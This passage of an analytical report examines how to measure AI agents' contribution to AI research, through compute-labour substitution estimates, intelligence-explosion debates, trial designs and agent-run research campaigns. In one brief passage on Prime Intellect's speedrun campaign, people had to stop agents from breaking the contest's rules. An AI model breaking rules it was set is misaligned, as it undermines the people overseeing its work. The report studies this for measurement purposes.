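| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version gave a σ of 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. The standard error is 0.10, so that estimate is compatible with a σ of 1, the boundary between the two.

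The data on research compute are the weakest. The press reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies all other R&D compute was about nine times that of the final runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but the assumption that it never changed does. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, that assumption means the number of frontier-sized experiments was constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

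If K is always T ÷ 3, training compute is on both sides of the second regression. Subtracting it leaves only headcount to explain, so σ depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. The data don't show how companies changed their experiments in response to prices.

The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with seven co-authors, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

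### Coding speed and research judgement

Forecasters who need a complete model have to choose a value of σ anyway. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will then be. It treats coding and "research taste" as separate skills. Better coding lets a project run experiments faster, while better research taste helps it set directions, choose experiments and learn from the results.

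The model calculates experiment throughput from coding labour and experiment compute, using the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu. It first raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, because people and agents who work in parallel get in each other's way, and compute to a power of 0.65. The median value of s is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87, so the inputs are mild complements. Research effort is then:

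research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

If coding labour and compute are equally important (γ = ½, chosen here for illustration), ten times as much coding labour would raise throughput about 1.7-fold, and a hundred times as much would raise it 2.9-fold. Ten times as much compute would double throughput. As coding improves further, the shortage of compute for experiments increasingly limits the gains.

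The power of 0.65 resembles the weighting exponent α, but it applies to the project's total compute, so throughput in this model doesn't depend on the number of runs. A team therefore can't inflate its throughput by splitting runs, but switching to informative proxy runs doesn't raise it either. The gain from that switch has to be counted as better taste, since it comes from choosing experiments well.

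Treating taste as a separate factor also shows that experiment counts don't measure how well experiments are chosen. Research effort doesn't change if agents double throughput but choose experiments half as well as people would. If they run the same number of experiments but choose them twice as well, research effort doubles while every index in this report stays the same.

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to about 200 times. The model also omits the likely shift, in a project with abundant AI labour and scarce compute, towards research that needs fewer chips.

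### How tightly compute limits research

Davidson (2025) makes that response in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, as part of an argument that compute limits research less than such formulas imply. A software intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Epoch AI had objected that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and had cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, with this estimate and both inputs equally important, unlimited labour would speed up AI research only about sixfold.

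| s | σ | Highest possible speedup with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible. An unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop them earlier, run them at smaller scale and optimise every piece of code. Most of these improvements have no close equivalent in a washing machine factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

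Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, not on compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a team can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips, so experiments can grow along with labour even if the number of chips is fixed. Davidson's best guess is that s lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would make little difference until research labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude.

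The main reply is that only experiments near frontier scale matter, and better algorithms don't allow more of those. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that greater efficiency makes compute for experiments and for frontier training go further by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. They consider the evidence mixed. Very small runs may reveal little about ever larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate from small scales and may get better at it.

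Davidson has two answers. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of frontier scale, which would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. Second, frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

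A commenter on the post questioned the second answer, arguing that a single company need not run fewer near-frontier experiments even if the world as a whole does. A company that spends $100 million per model instead of $1 million can still spend $50 million on 500 experiments, each at 0.1% of the new scale. Davidson thought companies had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but wasn't confident of it.

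In the same discussion, Davidson conceded that a formula based on near-frontier experiments holds up better than one based on raw compute. Another commenter had observed that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be a severe bottleneck. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford has changed much less, so this objection hardly affects it. If such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of a frontier run, that number is:

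E = 100 × total compute ÷ compute of the frontier run

If a company's research compute each year were always a third of the compute in its frontier training run, it could run 33 experiments a year that each used 1% of the frontier run's compute, however many chips it bought.

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the sceptical side, reporting that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer fits the claim about validation better than the claim about finding. Its inventors needed only very small experiments to find it, but most of its advantage appeared only at larger scale.

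This dispute is about how to weight experiments as much as it is about σ. If Davidson is right about extrapolation, small runs deserve nearly as much weight as large ones, and AI agents that launch many of them may really be speeding up research. If only near-frontier experiments matter, the right index counts only runs above a threshold that rises with the frontier, so adding small runs doesn't change it. Neither side has the run-level data to show which index has tracked past progress.

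### From more code to faster research

Lines of code raise the same problem as experiments, because AI makes both cheap to produce. In a July 2026 note, Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert one into research speed. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that they used to spend about half their time on coding, and that AI didn't help with the other half:

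researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

An uplift of 2.8 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast. The uplift depends little on how easily code can substitute for other research work. If substitution is hard (σ = 0.5), researchers would be writing code 23 times as fast and spending 17% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.75. If substitution is easy (σ = 2), they would be writing code 4.8 times as fast and spending 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.91.

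Research also needs compute, which agents don't create. Kwa applies the formula by Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute:

research speedup at fixed compute = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

Eight times as much code thus produces less than twice as much research. Doubling the pace of research on the same chips would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which by the same reasoning takes more than 12 times as much code. This helps explain how Anthropic could report so much more code and still say in April 2026 that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its pace of progress.

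All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. That estimate had a range of 1.2 to 2.6 and came from only ten people. Kwa corrects for this factor and allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which gives a researcher uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. With the same exponent, the research speedup is 1.4 to 1.5. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

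Researchers also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and code that redoes all of a project's statistics for a single check. Most people there get less than a 25-fold speedup on such work. Kwa reasons that if they spend their time sensibly, this code must be worth at least 1/25 as much as the code they would otherwise write by hand in the same amount of time.

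Tiny experiments have a similar minimum expected value, since a researcher who runs one presumably expects it to be worth the compute and the setup effort. As agents bring that effort close to zero, the minimum falls, and a growing count of experiments becomes weaker evidence that anyone expected to learn much from them.

### Comparisons that would isolate AI's effect

The change in the count from last year to this year combines AI's contribution with the effects of everything else that changed. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself speeds up research about 1.6-fold under the same formula (3^0.45). If researcher uplift rose from none to 2.8-fold in a year when compute tripled, research would go about 2.9 times as fast. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 2.9-fold speedup to AI, instead of the 1.77-fold speedup that AI contributed.

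An analyst can make the comparison fairer by choosing teams or periods with the same allocation of H100-equivalent hours, so that extra chips can't produce the difference. Dividing the experiment count by compute isn't enough, because the result is the inverse of the mean run size, and a team could raise it just by making its runs smaller.

The next step is to compare runs within size bands. In the before-and-after example, the bands that existed in both periods have ratios of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0. Weighting these ratios by the compute each band used in the first period gives an overall ratio of 0.91. The band of one-hour tests has no earlier figure to compare with, so the analyst should report it separately to keep it from dominating the result.

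Within a band, the most useful figures are probably the share of compute lost to failures, the staff time per completed experiment, and the time from deciding on an experiment to having its result. All three can improve even when the cluster is full. But comparing only within matched bands hides the benefit when a team learns to answer a question with a run from a lower band, so the analyst also needs a sample of proxy results checked at full size.

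Even with these adjustments, teams that adopt agents early may differ from those that wait. A developer could address this by giving teams access at different times, in random order, while keeping each team's compute fixed. Suppose two teams each complete 70 runs of a certain size a month. One gets agents in March and completes 90 runs in April. The other, still without agents, completes 77 because the company has also improved its cluster software. The estimated speedup from the agents is (90 ÷ 70) ÷ (77 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.17, rather than the 1.29 suggested by the first team's results alone. A real trial would need many teams, since a difference this small between two teams could easily be due to chance.

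The agents must also not affect the teams still waiting for them. If the waiting teams share a job queue with the others, agents that flood the queue with small jobs could slow them down and make the agents look more useful than they are. Sharing code would have the opposite effect, since the waiting teams would benefit from their colleagues' agents.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are the best way to improve on the shaky data behind this debate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute to measure how well one replaces the other. It notes that this is expensive and proposes reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour.

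It would be even easier for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress should be multiplied by about 1.46, 1.37 and 2, respectively. If managers instead expected progress to double with both but barely increase with either alone, their answers would suggest that compute and labour are strong complements. These answers would be opinions, however, and could be wrong. In the METR trial that measured lines of code, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

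Withholding AI altogether may no longer be practical. Kwa reports that METR couldn't run a newer randomised trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. A company could instead stagger access to each new model, though the trial would measure only the new model's improvement over the previous one.

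## Evidence from research campaigns run by AI agents

Research campaigns run by AI agents avoid the difficulty of finding people willing to work without AI. Several groups have published the runs, compute and results of such campaigns, so readers can check which measure rises as results improve.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released the best-known example, autoresearch, in March 2026. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and measures in bits per byte how well the model predicts unseen text (lower is better). The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise discards it. The blogger adlrocha writes in *Auto-research* that this allows about 12 runs an hour, or a hundred overnight.

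Karpathy's chart of one session, which Garry's List reproduces, shows 83 runs and 15 kept changes. Fortune (2026) describes a longer campaign of 700 runs in two days, which produced 20 useful changes. adlrocha reports another session, in which the agent worked for 10.5 hours on one H100 and improved the score by 2.82%. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many clouds, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours and got a 2.87% improvement.

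The table derives GPU-hours from five minutes per run in the first two rows, and from chips multiplied by hours in the last two.

| Campaign | Runs | GPU-hours | Result | Runs per kept change | GPU-hours per kept change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's chart | 83 | 6.9 | 15 changes kept | 5.5 | 0.46 |
| Two-day campaign | 700 | about 58 | 20 changes kept | 35 | about 2.9 |
| 10.5 hours on one GPU | about 126 | 10.5 | 2.82% better score | – | – |
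| SkyPilot, 16 GPUs | about 910 | 128 | 2.87% better score | – | – |

The figure of 58 GPU-hours is a rough guess. One GPU provides only 48 GPU-hours in two days, so Karpathy must have used more than one GPU or shorter runs than the guess assumes.

Between the first two campaigns, the number of runs rose more than eightfold, but the number of kept changes rose by only a third. SkyPilot's agent launched about seven times as many runs as the single-GPU agent and had 12 times as many GPU-hours, but it achieved almost the same percentage gain, finishing about a quarter sooner. It tested 10 to 13 variants at once, whereas an agent with one GPU can learn from each result before choosing the next test. The comparison is rough because some of SkyPilot's chips were H200s.

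The changes the agent found on a 12-layer model in the two-day campaign carried over easily to a 24-layer one, according to the *Leaderboard* of Karpathy's nanochat project. The leaderboard tracks how quickly eight H100s can train a model that matches the largest GPT-2, and the changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%.

Autoresearch can't help an analyst choose a weighting exponent because every run lasts five minutes. If the chips are the same, total compute is proportional to the raw count.

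### The same compute with different numbers of runs

Runs that crash are the main exception to the five-minute rule, and they can greatly distort the count. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods, each given 24 hours on one H200 to improve the autoresearch model, with each search repeated three times. A trial that ran out of memory usually failed within 30 seconds, so the methods that failed most often launched the most trials. The fourth column below is the number of trials multiplied by the share that didn't run out of memory.

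| Method | Trials | Out of memory | Remaining trials | Best score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMBO, Optuna version (tuner that uses a language model) | 629 | 61% | about 245 | 0.9882 |
| Random search | 568 | 56% | about 250 | 0.9873 |
| TPE (conventional tuner) | 317 | 11% | about 282 | 0.9768 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 302 | 5% | about 287 | 0.9770 |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen 27B | 289 | 1% | about 286 | 0.9904 |

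LLAMBO launched twice as many trials as TPE and did much worse. Leaving out failed trials brings the counts close together, but the counts still don't explain the difference in scores. The Qwen agent that could only choose settings completed about as many trials as TPE but had the worst score in the table, because it soon settled on a narrow range of settings. Every method used the same total compute, so comparing compute doesn't distinguish them either.

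*Large Discovery Models* (2026) compared its own search method with Karpathy's original loop, using five-minute runs on an H100 for both. The original loop stopped improving the model after about 255 runs, or 21 GPU-hours. The new method reduced bits per byte 2.4 times as much from the same starting point. Further runs of the original loop would have raised both the experiment count and the compute used without improving the model.

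In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned autoresearch into nine contests, such as making the model smaller or reaching a set quality sooner. They tested several harnesses, the programs that organise an agent's search. Each search could use up to 100 experiments of at most ten minutes' training on an A100. Four harnesses running Claude Opus 5 each cut the time to the required quality from 600 seconds to 270, but they first did so after 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments. At ten minutes each, that is 2 to 16.5 GPU-hours for the same result.

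One test varied the length of the runs while holding the total at 20 GPU-hours. The agent could train 60 candidates for 20 minutes each or fewer candidates for up to 100 minutes each. The 60 short runs found the smallest model, while longer runs produced larger models that predicted text better. The kind of progress therefore depended on how the same total compute was divided between the number of runs and their length. The search for a small model had a very loose quality limit, which probably favoured short runs.

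### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer history but includes only successes. In April 2026, a METR researcher used a coding agent to help classify its 77 records by how obvious each idea was. Overall, the records made training 31 times as fast. Shallow ideas, such as changing a setting, and moderate ones, which require some expertise, together contributed a factor of about 21. Because speedups multiply, deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

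The same analysis sorted the records by origin. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas a 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas invented for the contest a 1.6-fold speedup. Inventions became more common later, when contributors had caught up with published research.

Four records credit an AI system along with a person:

| Record | AI system | Main change |
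|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | More efficient training across several chips |
| 60 | Locus | Faster code for calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

Station also discovered that one setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, and none had an original main idea. Recent human records are similar, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. They also can't show whether runs, compute or spending best tracked the gains, because the developers didn't disclose their failed attempts or their compute.

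Prime Intellect's campaign is much better documented and used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours. Its agents entered a track of the contest scored by training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect reports a final record of 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

The runs contributed very unevenly to that result. In one phase, the agents had to propose new ideas instead of recombining known ones, and they never beat the baseline. Pruning rounds, in which they removed components to see which ones mattered, made up about 5% of all runs, but one thorough round, which also retuned some settings, saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. Neither the raw count nor GPU-hours would have shown that pruning was the more productive work.

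Some of the progress also came from outside the campaign. Claude learned of a useful optimizer, Contra-Muon, only after a restart, when it looked up other people's recent entries. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing but sometimes to stop them from breaking rules or fixating on one method.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that doesn't require counting runs. It is the amount of money at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective than the researchers only below that amount. METR calculated the horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun.

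METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together improved training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model that examined the code changes for many records estimated 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates for the six known records were too low, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 16. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400 of labour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

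METR ignored the contributors' compute because it was cheap. One contributor had spent about $3,000 on compute for 18 records, or roughly $170 each, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR then had six AI models work on record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. This budget covered both the agent's own inference and the GPU time for its experiments. METR reran every solution that appeared to make progress at least 40 times, and plotted the confirmed improvement against the money spent so far. The expenditure horizon is the spending, E, at which the agent's curve meets the human line:

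agent's improvement after spending E (in %) = E ÷ $2,500

The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Two other models had positive horizons, and the lower was about $600. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the solutions.

Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program to reach its 1%, mostly by trying different combinations of a few settings, so the raw count is a poor measure of its progress. Spending was a better measure for the newer models, whose improvement rose roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. But spending didn't explain the differences between models, since the two weakest gained nothing however much they spent.

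Compute for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because it gave the agents continuous access to all 32 chips. It expects that a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, since the agents' improvement levelled off.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
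|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The true human cost could well be higher than $2,500, because METR didn't include another 500 hours that one contributor estimated spending on thinking and talking about the contest. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours come to about 28 per record, more than the average of 24 that the two contributors reported.

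METR also cautions that the measure covers only agents working alone, although people and agents working together may do better than either would alone. It adds that the measure works best when progress is steady, and that a horizon can mislead if the developer has already trained the model on the same problem. METR discarded earlier attempts that started from record 12 because the models seemed to know later records. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting.

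The expenditure horizon is harder to inflate than the indices in earlier sections. An agent gains nothing by splitting one job into ten, and padding its runs only makes its improvement look more expensive. But an analyst needs a task with a numerical score and an estimate of how much people would pay to raise it.

### Agents and experts with equal compute

In the speedrun comparison, agents could use far more compute than people had used. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same budget of 40 hours on one H100. The eight tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, based on Opus 4.8, implemented the experiments for both groups. At least two experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt served as the baseline.

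Jaffe and Sherburn measure how efficiently a model uses compute:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. An index of total compute would show a 57% drop in throughput if the model stopped at that point, and no change if it used the whole budget.

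The cost difference was much larger. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The full GPU budget costs only $100 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, so nearly all of the human cost was salary. Spending therefore measures something quite different here than in METR's agent runs, where most of the money went to experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 write and run its own code instead of passing instructions to a separate coding agent. With this setup, it launched about three times as many training runs within the same compute budget, and model use cost about half as much ($101 instead of $190). Its compute multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with the separate coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Judged by a raw count of runs, research would have seemed three times as fast, while judged by spending on agents, about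 half as much work would have seemed to be happening.

The experts and models also used their runs differently. The strongest experts first repeated a run to see how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated a run with a new seed. It also often put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, so counting experiments would show less activity by the model than counting runs would.

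### Where agents' compute goes

Other campaigns show how much the meaning of "a run" varies. The autoresearch row below uses the standard five-minute run.

| Campaign | Runs or experiments | GPU-hours | GPU-hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 83 | 6.9 | 0.08 |
| Prime Intellect | about 10,000 | about 14,000 | 1.4 |
| Architecture research over ten weeks | about 150 | about 2,400 | 16 |
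| Medical image analysis | 62 | 5,462 | 88 |
| Recommendation systems | 1,252 completed | about 360,000 | about 260 |

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes the ten-week campaign. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes the largest campaign, in which agents spent 31 days improving a recommendation model. The agents completed 1,252 runs, 155 of which only measured random variation. Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to restart, mostly because of temporary faults in the computing system. These attempts made up 69% of the total but only about 11% of the running time, so the figure of 260 GPU-hours excludes them.

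In the medical campaign, weighting by compute would give each failed experiment more weight, on average, than each successful one. In *Camyla* (2026), agents tried twice to beat a baseline on each of 31 sets of medical images. The search stopped as soon as it succeeded, so successful experiments used 64.9 GPU-hours on average and unsuccessful ones 130.3. Those averages imply 40 successes and 22 failures, so failures were 35% of the experiments but used 52% of the compute. For this campaign, the raw count was a better guide to success than the compute-weighted count, though a count of successes would have been better than either.

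High utilisation isn't a reliable sign of progress either. *ComputeWise* (2026) replays recorded training runs on a simulated GPU to test agents without real chips. One agent kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time and got the right answer, but took 19 hours. The benchmark therefore scores agents on their time to a correct answer. In *Athanor* (2026), a four-day campaign on post-training methods, jobs also occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the chips were computing for only about 75%. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own inference was 9%. When GPU time makes up that much of the bill, spending and compute are nearly equivalent measures.

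### Limits of a single small benchmark

Most of these campaigns reward an agent for raising one score on one small model. Chance can produce some of the gains. When Karpathy trained the same nanochat model seven times with identical settings, three runs fell short of the GPT-2 score and four exceeded it. An agent that judges each change by one run will therefore keep some changes that raised the score only by chance.

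Short runs can also favour changes that work only in short runs. Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had found using ten-minute training runs and ran each for an hour. One reached in 30 minutes the quality that the original program reached in about 48. But by the end of the hour, all six were worse than the original, partly because some had learning rates that fell to nearly zero too early. The underlying ideas were still useful in longer runs. When an agent could select and adapt ideas from all the searches, with an hour of training per run, it found a model of the same size that beat the original by 2% (0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295).

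A fixed time limit also ties the result to the hardware. On a B200, a newer and faster chip, the method in *Large Discovery Models* reached 0.902 bits per byte in 59 runs, better than its best result on the H100. Part of the improvement may be because the B200 can process more text in five minutes.

Researchers at AI companies often lack a clear score to aim for. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of this by hiding the scoring method and validation data on some of their tasks, so the models had to build their own tests. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The tests that Opus 4.5 made from its training data often predicted the real score poorly.
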